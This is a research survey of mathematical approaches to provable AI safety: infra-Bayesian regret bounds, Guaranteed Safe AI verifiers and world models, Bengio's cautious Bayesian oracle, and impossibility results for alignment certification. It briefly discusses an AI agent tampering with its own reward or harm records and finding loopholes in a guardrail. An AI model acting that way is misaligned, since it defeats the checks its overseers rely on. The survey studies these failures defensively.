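This can save a lot of space. Suppose a machine has to check whether a sequence of zeros and ones repeats every 40 symbols. A single table needs over a trillion states, because it has to remember the last 40 symbols. A string machine can instead use a chain of 40 small transducers. The first checks that symbols 1, 41, 81 and so on are all equal, the second does the same for symbols 2, 42, 82 and so on, and each passes the sequence on only if its check succeeds. Each transducer needs about 120 states to keep its place in the cycle and remember one symbol, so the whole chain needs fewer than 5,000.

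In *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) studied how long such machines take to run. They assign a size to every input and output, and prove that when a transducer has finitely many output states, the size of its output is at most a linear function of the sizes of its inputs. So in any fixed machine made of such transducers, the total size of their main inputs also grows at most linearly. Together with a bound on each transducer's running time, this bounds the running time of the whole machine. Size can grow much faster when transducers are added, because a chain of 30 that each double their input increases its size about a billionfold. Cataltepe and Kosoy therefore also give conditions under which the running time stays polynomial.

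These theorems apply only to deterministic machines, and they cover running a machine but not planning in an environment that the machine describes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves control and learning algorithms for string machines to future research.

Others are also working on how to build models from parts. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2025) uses category theory, the mathematics behind string machines, to study the minimal assumptions under which such composition is robust. Kosoy also considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn under something like a frugal universal prior, in which case a theory of deep learning could reveal what that prior is. She gives this route lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might speed up AI capabilities.

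### What a frugal language has to leave out

Computational hardness limits how expressive these languages can be. An environment that rewards the agent only for satisfying every clause of a 3-SAT formula can be described in little more space than it takes to list the clauses. As in the earlier hardness proofs, an algorithm that could plan quickly in all such environments could also solve 3-SAT quickly. So unless NP = RP, a language that meets the planning requirement cannot have short descriptions for all of these environments.

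String machines do have short descriptions for these environments. One transducer can check one clause, and a chain of transducers can check the whole formula, just as the earlier chain checks for repetition. Planning against a string machine can therefore be intractable even when the machine itself runs quickly, so the language needs further restrictions before it can support a frugal prior. Kosoy expects some restrictions to be necessary, since an unrestricted version can simulate any computer program. Polytope-MDPs avoid the problem because parts placed side by side do not interact, whereas the clauses of a formula share variables. In real environments, however, such parts may interact, as when an oven and a kettle share a fuse.

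Liberatore, in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, shows that some environments with compact descriptions as MDPs have policies that take more than polynomial space to write down, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Complexity theorists usually assume that it does not collapse, which is a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. An agent with polynomial memory could not store such a policy, even if it had unlimited time to plan.

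Some environments with compact descriptions can still be learned quickly. In a factored MDP, several variables make up the state, and each typically depends on only a few others. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives a polynomial-time learning algorithm for a class that includes these environments, provided the value function is linear in features that fit the way the state divides into variables. The number of states can be exponential in the number of variables, so the algorithm can take far less time than learning a table with an entry for every state.

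### Hypotheses that leave some things open

The world contains hard puzzles and other agents, some as complex as the learner itself. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the simulation never ends. A realistic agent therefore has to learn even though none of its hypotheses fully describes the truth. Most guarantees for structured environments, however, assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

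Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over what will happen, where an ordinary hypothesis gives only one. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and the environment may behave according to any of them. A household robot's hypothesis could give precise probabilities for how plates slide and doors swing, but only a range of possibilities for what people will do. The hypothesis is true as long as the world stays within that range, even if people react to the robot in ways that no fixed distribution captures.

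The guarantee compares the agent with the best result it could secure in the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If M(a) is the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after decision a, the regret over T rounds is

$$\max_{\theta}\left(T\cdot\max_a\,\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\right),$$

where r is the reward and θ ranges over all ways the environment can behave that are consistent with M.

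Suppose the robot can carry dishes through the hall, where it succeeds 60% of the time, or through the kitchen, where its success rate is between 50% and 90% depending on who is there. The hall has the better worst case, so the benchmark is 60%. Now suppose people are in fact considerate, and another of the robot's hypotheses puts the kitchen's success rate at 80% or more. Both hypotheses are true, but the more informative one sets a higher benchmark, so an algorithm with low regret against every hypothesis must succeed about 80% of the time.

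This choice of benchmark avoids a known lower bound. Theorists who study changing environments more often compare the agent with the policy that would have done best in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy note in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this type of regret is exponential in the horizon on some environments. Suppose a door has a keypad, and the hypothesis leaves open whether any code works. If a code works, the best policy in hindsight is to enter it, but the agent may need exponentially many attempts to find it. The infra-Bayesian benchmark is instead set by the worst case, in which no code works, so it is zero and the agent incurs no regret for failing to open the door.

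The same example shows that such a guarantee can be weak. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but its worst case is the lowest possible reward, and every agent gets at least that much. The guarantee is only as informative as the most informative true hypothesis in the class.

### The regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy

Appel and Kosoy prove their bounds by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient and its algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, to hypotheses that are sets. In their version, the running estimate of the environment comes from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that starts with some wealth and bets against any market forecast outside the range it allows. The market sets its forecasts so that the total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept violating a true hypothesis, that hypothesis would eventually own more than the total wealth, which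 is impossible.

With a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the forecasts' total squared error relative to the true hypothesis stays below about 19, no matter how long the run is. But a forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overestimate the reward. For example, a forecast of 0.9 does this if the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is always 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the market overestimates the reward.

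Their main example is the robust MDP, in which every state and action has a set of possible transition distributions. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, they obtain a regret of

$$\tilde O\!\left(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\right).$$

The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so theirs is better over long runs. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the average loss falls below 0.1 after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For robust linear bandits, where the hypotheses form a Z-dimensional family, they reduce the dependence on Z from quadratic to linear.

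The result for robust MDPs assumes finitely many states and actions, a known reward function, and episodes that restart. It also assumes that at least one permitted behavior of the environment keeps the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret that grows as √T with a polynomial factor in H, S and A. A fast algorithm exists if the learner can see which distribution the environment chose, but they consider that assumption unnatural for their purpose.

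The bound therefore covers the case where no hypothesis fully describes the world, but it does not address the other obstacles Kosoy lists. It grows with the number of states, and a frugal language is meant to avoid that growth. The restarts also undo any trap at the end of each episode.

### Ambiguous online learning

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses could also help an agent build a model one part at a time, since each partial model leaves open what the agent hasn't learned yet. But the worst case depends on the reward, so two agents with different goals would treat the same gap in their knowledge differently. One might expect model-building to depend less strongly on goals.

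Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies partial models without a reward. In each round, the learner may predict several labels at once. The prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and contains nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, if the true hypothesis allows a visitor to arrive only at nine or ten, predicting "nine or ten" is always correct, but adding "eleven" makes the prediction a mistake. The learner therefore cannot avoid mistakes by listing every label.

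For every class of hypotheses, the smallest possible number of mistakes in N rounds stays constant, grows as √N or grows in proportion to N, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √N is about a thousand mistakes, while growth in proportion to N means that the learner keeps making mistakes at a substantial rate. The same three rates appear in "apple tasting", an older problem in which the learner finds out the right answer only when it predicts 1, just as a person has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good.

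Kosoy describes this as her first rigorous step towards a theory of compositional learning. In unpublished work, she found that the measure of a class's difficulty behaves well under some ways of splitting the class into parts. But her attempts to derive computationally efficient algorithms from the framework have produced little so far, and she is now more optimistic about other approaches. One reason is that the work with Appel suggests an easier version of the problem, in which the learner predicts only one label. In her later review of the agenda, she called the search for a frugal language "still very much open".

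### Objections and replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed a draft of the agenda, doubts that future AI systems will resemble Bayesian agents. Deep Q-learning, for example, trains a neural network to estimate Q-values and keeps no explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities. Kosoy replies that the algorithm's inner workings do not matter. She argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret that vanishes in the long run relative to some natural prior. She thinks deep reinforcement learning has this property, although nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

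In her reply, she explains why a theory of priors could apply to neural networks, but she gives no guarantee for any existing network. Such a guarantee requires knowing the prior and the rate at which regret falls, and she says both are missing. The prior might give the actual environment a tiny probability, and the rate might allow a trillion mistakes before the regret becomes small.

Byrnes also suspects that infra-Bayesianism may require too much computation to use in practice, though he thinks it could still clarify concepts and help with proofs. The later regret bounds with Appel do not settle this, because they leave the question of efficiency open even for small robust MDPs.

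Byrnes and Kosoy also disagree about method. Byrnes expects safe AI to require specific solutions to specific problems, such as an agent tampering with its own reward signal. Kosoy prefers to state a property that would make an AI safe and then prove that an algorithm has it, which would cover such failures without separate fixes. The proof covers a failure only if the mathematical model allows that failure to occur. If the model assumes that rewards always arrive uncorrupted, the agent cannot tamper with them, so a proof within that model would not address the problem. Kosoy's list of open problems partly reflects this concern, since it includes how to define an agent that cares about things it cannot directly observe.

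Another critic remarked that Kosoy's proofs tend to assume that humans have many convenient properties and then remove those properties one by one. Kosoy agreed. She starts with whatever assumptions leave the core difficulty intact, solves that version of the problem and then weakens the assumptions. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but said that most of the work still lay ahead and that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive soon enough.

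### Do the lower bounds refute the programme?

AISI has asked for guarantees of this kind through its Alignment Project. It wants them to cover agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, so that alignment proofs apply to real systems as well as theoretical models. It asks for a computable prior or language that favors simple hypotheses, with the time needed for optimal planning under the prior and the resulting regret both polynomial in the description length. It suggests string machines and polytope-MDPs as examples, and says it knows of no earlier work on the question.

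This request concerns regret averaged over the prior, which is a weaker guarantee than Kosoy wants, but known hardness results still limit how it could be met. Optimal planning under a prior is NP-hard for a few small deterministic environments with traps, and any reasonably rich language can describe those environments. Unless P = NP, a solution must exclude traps or plan less than optimally.

The exponential sample bounds for a linear Q\* threaten Kosoy's programme less than they may seem to, because their hard environments hide an arbitrary secret, as the password game does. The hidden door in the leaking complete graph with 10,000 features, for example, amounts to about 50 random bits. A regret bound that allows for random bits could permit slow learning there and still guarantee fast learning in more structured environments. If someone proves such a bound, it will be compatible with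 these lower bounds, but it will guarantee very little for an agent in the leaking graph.

Computational hardness is a more serious constraint. When a 3-SAT formula has only one solution, the clauses determine it, so allowing for randomness does not help. The language therefore has to leave out many environments that are easy to describe. The agent can cover those environments only with partial hypotheses, and its guarantee is then only as good as the worst case under those hypotheses.

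No known lower bound refutes the programme, but together the known bounds rule out a language that is as expressive as ordinary programs and always allows fast planning. It is unresolved whether a less expressive language can describe enough of the world to be useful. Proving that none can would require a precise definition of "enough", which is still missing from Kosoy's requirement that the prior include models sophisticated enough for the real world.

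## The view that guarantees should come from checking plans against a model

A learning guarantee has to cover everything an agent might do in every environment of a class. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek a guarantee only for what the AI proposes to do. Developers may train the AI however they like, but a checker reviews each plan before it is carried out and approves it only if it can show that the plan is safe according to an explicit model of the environment.

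### The three parts

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, which gives the possible consequences of each action, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable ones. The third part is a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI's policy meets the specification in that model. The world model can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some things open, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do. If the specification limits the probability of harm, the verifier has to show that

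$$\max_{P \in m(\pi)} P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \rho,$$

where m(π) is the set of distributions over events that the model allows under policy π, and ρ is the accepted risk.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never touch anyone while it is moving. Its world model might assume nothing about how people move except that nobody exceeds two metres per second. The robot drives at up to one metre per second and needs half a second to stop. In that time, the gap between a person and the robot can shrink by at most 1.5 metres, so a policy of braking whenever someone comes within two metres passes the check. The verifier doesn't need to predict anyone's path, but the guarantee fails if someone moves faster than the model assumes.

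Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through a learned black-box simulator, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. The weakest verifiers are ad hoc tests. For strong guarantees, the verifier must at least be able to calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has not checked after a finite time. A proved upper limit on the probability of failure is better still.

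### Why checking avoids the bounds on learning

The exponential lower bounds apply to finding a near-optimal policy. In the leaking complete graph, for example, no online algorithm can reliably find the hidden door. Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't promise that the AI will find it. If none of the AI's plans passes the check, a simple backup controller takes over or nothing happens, and the system loses reward without becoming unsafe.

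Checking can also be much faster than searching. In the 3-SAT environments of Kane and colleagues, finding the hidden assignment is as hard as solving the formula. But anyone who has the formula can check a proposed assignment against 400 clauses by looking up at most 1,200 values. The check is the same whether the assignment came from a neural network, a SAT solver or a guess.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a world model may be simpler than a good policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. This is a good argument for writing down models, but a simple model doesn't make verification easy. It is still very hard to check that a given chess strategy never loses.

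### What the world model has to get right

Engineers can write world models by hand for well-understood machines. For systems that involve people or economies, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to supply much of the model, in which case the lower bounds on learning apply again.

Suppose one of the 2^40 codes on a silent keypad sets off an explosion and all the others are harmless. A model that always predicts "harmless" will pass any realistic test on random codes, and finding the dangerous one takes about half a trillion trials on average. A cautious model can avoid this error by treating the effect of every untried code as unknown. That model is correct from the start and the guarantee holds, but the verifier will reject every untried code, which restricts the agent to what is already known to be safe.

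Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001, and establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes roughly 300,000 independent test steps without an error. The test steps must also come from the conditions that the policy will create, since a misspecified model can be accurate in some situations and badly wrong in others.

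Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that accurate models are possible. But the AI's knowledge may be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can audit. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and auditability in models of human behavior, since a highly accurate one would itself amount to a general AI, so they suggest modelling people by a range of possible behaviors.

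### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to bound the risk of an action when many world models fit the data. They compare the models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member foresees, but the committee can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member. The method ignores theories that the data have made very implausible.

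The theories are ranked by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data so far. A theory stays on the list if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let P(i\*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δ·P(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

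$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{list}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

The proof only has to show that the true theory stays on the list. Data generated by the true theory tend to support it, in the sense that the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior probability never rises. By Ville's inequality, this quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ·P(i\*), which is above α. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 0.01, α has to be just under 0.00001.

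This guarantee holds from the first step and doesn't require independent data or exploration by the agent. Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler rule for independent data, which uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. That rule is valid once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the original list and has a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing, the posterior can fail to settle. For example, if a coin is fair but the only two theories give heads a probability of 1/3 and 2/3, the posterior will swing between them forever. Even when the posterior settles on the theory that fits best overall, that theory may underestimate a rare harm, because rare events hardly affect the fit.

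The choice of α also depends on P(i\*), the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows in practice. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and the prior halves with each bit, then α has to be below about 10⁻³² for δ = 0.01, so the list will include extremely implausible theories. In the keypad example with one explosive code, if all codes are equally likely at the start to be the explosive one, the list includes a theory for each untried code in which that code is explosive. The method therefore rejects every untried code, although the average risk per code is about one in a trillion.

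Bengio and colleagues saw the same caution in a small experiment. An agent had up to 25 turns on ten slot machines whose average payouts depended on a hidden list of ten bits, and a machine exploded if it paid out too much. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α prevented most explosions but ruled out almost every action, so the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. Intermediate values performed much like a simple average over the theories. The theorem requires a very small α here, below 0.0001 for δ = 0.1, because there are 1,024 possible bit lists.

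The method can also guard against tampering. Until someone tampers with the records of harm, the theories "harm is what happens" and "harm is what the records show" fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay on the list. The agent can then avoid the first act of tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the true theory.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio stresses that computing good posteriors takes unlimited computing power in the limit, but not unlimited data. He hopes neural networks can approximate them. Several problems remain open, including how to stop the acting agent from finding loopholes in the approximation and how to limit overcaution. For overcaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior.

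### Can a verifier be sound, complete and fast?

Even a perfect world model is useless if the verifier can't finish its work. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of the following properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

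The first of two theorems states that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For feedforward ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, the proof uses an earlier result that deciding whether any input violates a simple condition on the output is NP-complete. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, it uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what a program computes. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context length and finite precision fall under the first case.

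The theorem is too broad for feedforward networks, because it covers "any non-trivial" property. Whether the output is positive when all inputs are zero is a non-trivial property, and it can be checked by evaluating the network once. But alignment means good behavior on a vast range of inputs, and the hardness result applies to conditions of that kind, assuming P ≠ NP.

The second theorem states that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. The argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so some aligned system and some misaligned one will give the same answers on all of them. The procedure must reject both to remain sound. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values.

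This proof has a gap. By Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05 without testing any inputs. Even a verifier limited to tests can separate the two example systems with one test at 0.05. Agarwal also derives that n tests must miss at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of aligned systems, but only by choosing the boundary of alignment after the verifier has chosen its tests.

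The accompanying experiment supports the same conclusion. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square, then applied bound propagation, which uses the weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum output for a whole region. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. So a fast and sound method can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation, a possibility that the proof of the second theorem leaves out. An exact check would also be quick here, because the 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each.

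The second theorem still describes a real limit on testing from outside. If a network misbehaves on only one 40-digit binary input, a tester who can't see the weights may need a trillion attempts to find it. The conclusion that no verifier can have all three properties also still holds, because it follows from the first theorem alone. But for feedforward networks it then depends on P ≠ NP, whereas Agarwal presents the second theorem as an independent barrier that would remain if P = NP.

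Any two of the properties are available together.

| Kept | Given up | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | exact solvers for small networks | exponential time in the worst case |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | bound propagation over a limited region | rejects some safe systems |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | a pass mark on a proxy score | passes some unsafe systems |

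Guaranteed Safe AI can work with a verifier that is sound and tractable, even if it rejects some safe plans. But a verifier that rejects every plan is also sound and tractable, so the verifier must be judged by how many useful plans it accepts. Checking one plan that covers the next ten minutes is also a smaller task than certifying a whole neural network on all inputs.

The AI can help by supplying a proof of safety along with its plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. But a safe plan may not have a short proof of its safety. Unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true statements about all possible inputs have no proof of polynomial length.

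### How much must people agree on?

Dalrymple and colleagues want the safety specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication such an agreement can take. N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect values within ε of each other, with high probability. In the worst case, any protocol needs at least

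$$\Omega\!\left(M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

bits. For 10 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes, if the unstated constant is 1. With 1,000 objectives and a million agents, it gives 830 terabytes, or 830 megabytes per agent.

These amounts are large but not impossible. This bound does not support Nayebi's claim that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable unless the number of objectives or agents is astronomical. A stronger bound for a narrower class of protocols also grows with the number of states, D. It replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If a state consists of 40 yes-or-no facts and ν = 0.1, the group of 100 agents needs about 1.4 petabytes.

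Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement, but the upper bound on the number of messages it uses grows as M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For the same group with ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 10²⁵ messages, far more than the number known to be necessary. In another example in the paper, the upper bound for two agents with limited computing power is vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Because both figures are upper bounds, faster protocols may exist.

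The lower bound holds for some combination of beliefs and objectives, so people who already think alike may need much less discussion. A specification can also take effect without everyone agreeing on expected values. For example, a safety board can quickly adopt the single objective "The robot never touches anyone while it is moving", although its members may still disagree about what counts as touching. The bound matters more for the most ambitious specification that Dalrymple and colleagues list, which would encode everything people might want in every context.

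Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values. A small set is easier to agree on, but it leaves out more of what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple stand-in for harm can work well in normal use and fail once a capable AI optimizes against it, so a specification may have to be very accurate.

### Dickson's critique and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

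He also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 researchers managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

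Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original paper, answers that a model can be sound without being precise (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to guarantee safety if the danger starts at 60. For the virus, she proposes checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

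This answers the claim that one must simulate a whole body, but the rule is sound only if it covers every route to harm. Dickson mentions one it would miss, where someone uses gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. No proof within the model can establish that the list is complete.

Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short periods can be enough if there is a reliable backup. In the design she describes, a capable AI controls the system only while a simpler, more conservative controller could still bring it back to safety. The simpler controller takes over if the next two steps might lead to a state it couldn't recover from. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. But someone still has to show which states the backup can recover from, and the design doesn't help with mistakes that no controller can undo.

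She limits the approach to areas with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains. She considers it unsuitable for making chatbots safe or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Ammann's post also answers Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He objected in a comment under the post that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but to the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that the approach matters. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper had appeared less than a year earlier.

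Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it is too late. AI has since become very good at proofs. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will also draft models and look for gaps in specifications, with human experts auditing the results. A proof checker can confirm a proof automatically, but there is no equivalent test of whether a model matches the world.

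### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called *Safeguarded AI*, initially under Dalrymple, to develop this approach. An early page for the programme gives its budget as £59 million. One part was to build a shared language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Another was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs.

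In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had stopped the selection process for the machine-learning team because the programme's leaders had come to expect that general progress in AI would soon provide many of the same capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA moved its efforts to a more ambitious version of the language and platform, and later announced a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Ammann now directs the programme and has published a second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

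ARIA is putting £22 million into eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals accepts applications on a rolling basis, though ARIA expects to fund only a few.

Software is a favourable case for Guaranteed Safe AI, because the code supplies most of the world model and nobody has to learn that part from data. These projects can show how well AI writes specifications and proofs for large programs, but they will provide much less evidence about whether anyone can build a sound model of a hospital or an economy.

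## Do the assumptions survive small errors and limited data?

The guarantees for linear MDPs, Bellman-complete features and other structured classes assume that the learner's model class contains the truth. Features for a real environment are at best nearly right, and the data often come from a fixed source, such as hospital records, that the learner can't add to. If small errors cause only small losses, engineers can treat the structural assumptions as approximations. Otherwise, a guarantee may fail in an environment that violates its assumptions too slightly to notice.

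### Features that are nearly right

Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that a modest error can make learning exponentially hard. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of d features predicts the Q-function of every policy to within η. Some environments of this kind have only two actions per state, yet any algorithm that comes within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9 needs on the order of

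$$\min\left\{|\mathcal S|,\; 2^H,\; \exp(d\eta^2/16)\right\}$$

episodes, where |𝒮| is the number of states. The last term overtakes 2^H once η is about 3.3 times √(H/d). The bound holds even if the learner knows every transition in advance.

With 10,000 features and a horizon of 40, the lower bound is about 72 billion episodes for an error of 0.2 but only about 500 for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. With a million features, an error of 0.02 is enough to raise the bound to 72 billion. Du and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often have very many features, which lowers the error needed for a large bound.

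The proof uses a binary tree that works like the silent keypad, with a single final state that gives a reward of 1. The features are nearly perpendicular vectors, a technique Weisz and colleagues later adapted for their own bound. The small overlaps between the vectors are the approximation error. Anyone can assign these vectors without knowing the code, so they don't help the learner find it.

Random vectors almost always work in this construction, so almost all feature maps make the tree a hard instance. Du and colleagues therefore argue that their bounds are not pathological. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a network trained on the task doesn't produce random features. Random features contain no information about the reward, and the tree is hard for any learner whose features lack that information.

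The way the error is measured also matters. Du and colleagues prove the same bound for an approximately linear MDP in which each transition probability is off by at most η. With a thousand possible next states, errors of 0.001 each can add up to 1, which misplaces half of the total probability. Polynomial algorithms for linear MDPs can still tolerate errors whose sum over all next states is small.

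### Telling informative features from noise

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, ask how small the error must be before the features have to contain useful information. They study a one-step problem with N actions, only one of which pays. Random vectors can represent the rewards to within η as long as

$$\eta\sqrt d \;\ge\; \sqrt{8\ln N}.$$

For a trillion actions and 10,000 features, that allows an error of 0.15, so features with that much error may be random. Reducing the error to 0.001 with random vectors would take about 221 million features, so a set of 10,000 features that achieves 0.001 must contain information about the rewards.

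Van Roy and Dong also prove that learning is efficient when η√d is small enough. For a tolerated loss of 1/4, a value of at most 0.01 is enough. With a trillion actions, their lower bound applies once η√d reaches about 15, and they leave the values in between open.

Their analysis also shows that adding features improves the guarantee only if the error η falls faster than 1/√d. Adding random features reduces the error in proportion to 1/√d, so η√d stays the same.

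### From a small error to a large loss

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows what a learner can achieve despite the error. In the one-step problem, the learner measures the rewards of about 4d log log d well-chosen actions, fits the weights by least squares, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Each prediction is a sum of the measured rewards multiplied by coefficients. If the actions are chosen well, the absolute values of these coefficients sum to at most √(2d), so errors of η in the measurements add at most η√(2d) to the error of a prediction. The learner therefore loses at most about 2η(1 + √(2d)).

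For 10,000 features and an error of 0.001, η√d is 0.1, so the possible loss is roughly a hundred times the error. With the constants included, the guarantee is a loss of at most about 0.28. More accuracy quickly becomes very expensive in the worst case:

| Tolerated loss | Queries, for d = 10,000 and η = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | more than 10¹³⁵ necessary |
| 0.005 | about 2.6 × 10²¹ necessary |
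| 0.01 | about 134,000 necessary |
| 0.285 | about 89,000 sufficient |

In the hard cases behind the first three rows, one hidden action has a higher reward than the rest by exactly the tolerated loss. A learner that misses it loses 0.002 in the first row. The lower bound therefore rules out fine precision, but the upper bound still guarantees that the learner avoids very large losses.

More experience doesn't remove the remaining loss. Over n rounds of the same problem, the regret bound of Lattimore and colleagues contains a term of about ηn√d, which allows a loss of about 0.1 per round however long the agent runs.

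Whether a loss of 0.1 is acceptable depends on what the reward measures. A recommendation system that earns 90% of the possible reward may be good enough. But if the reward is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a harmful one, a loss of 0.1 permits harm in one episode out of ten. To reduce that to one in a thousand, 10,000 features would have to be accurate to within 0.00001, even before accounting for constants. They would have to be that accurate for every action, including those nobody has tried.

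Longer tasks need still more accuracy. Lattimore and colleagues extend their result to reinforcement learning with a generative model, assuming that the features predict the Q-function of every policy to within η. (If only Q\* is linear, the exponential bounds apply even when η is zero.) They multiply each later reward by a further factor of γ, so that 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. The guaranteed loss is then of order

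$$\frac{\eta\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

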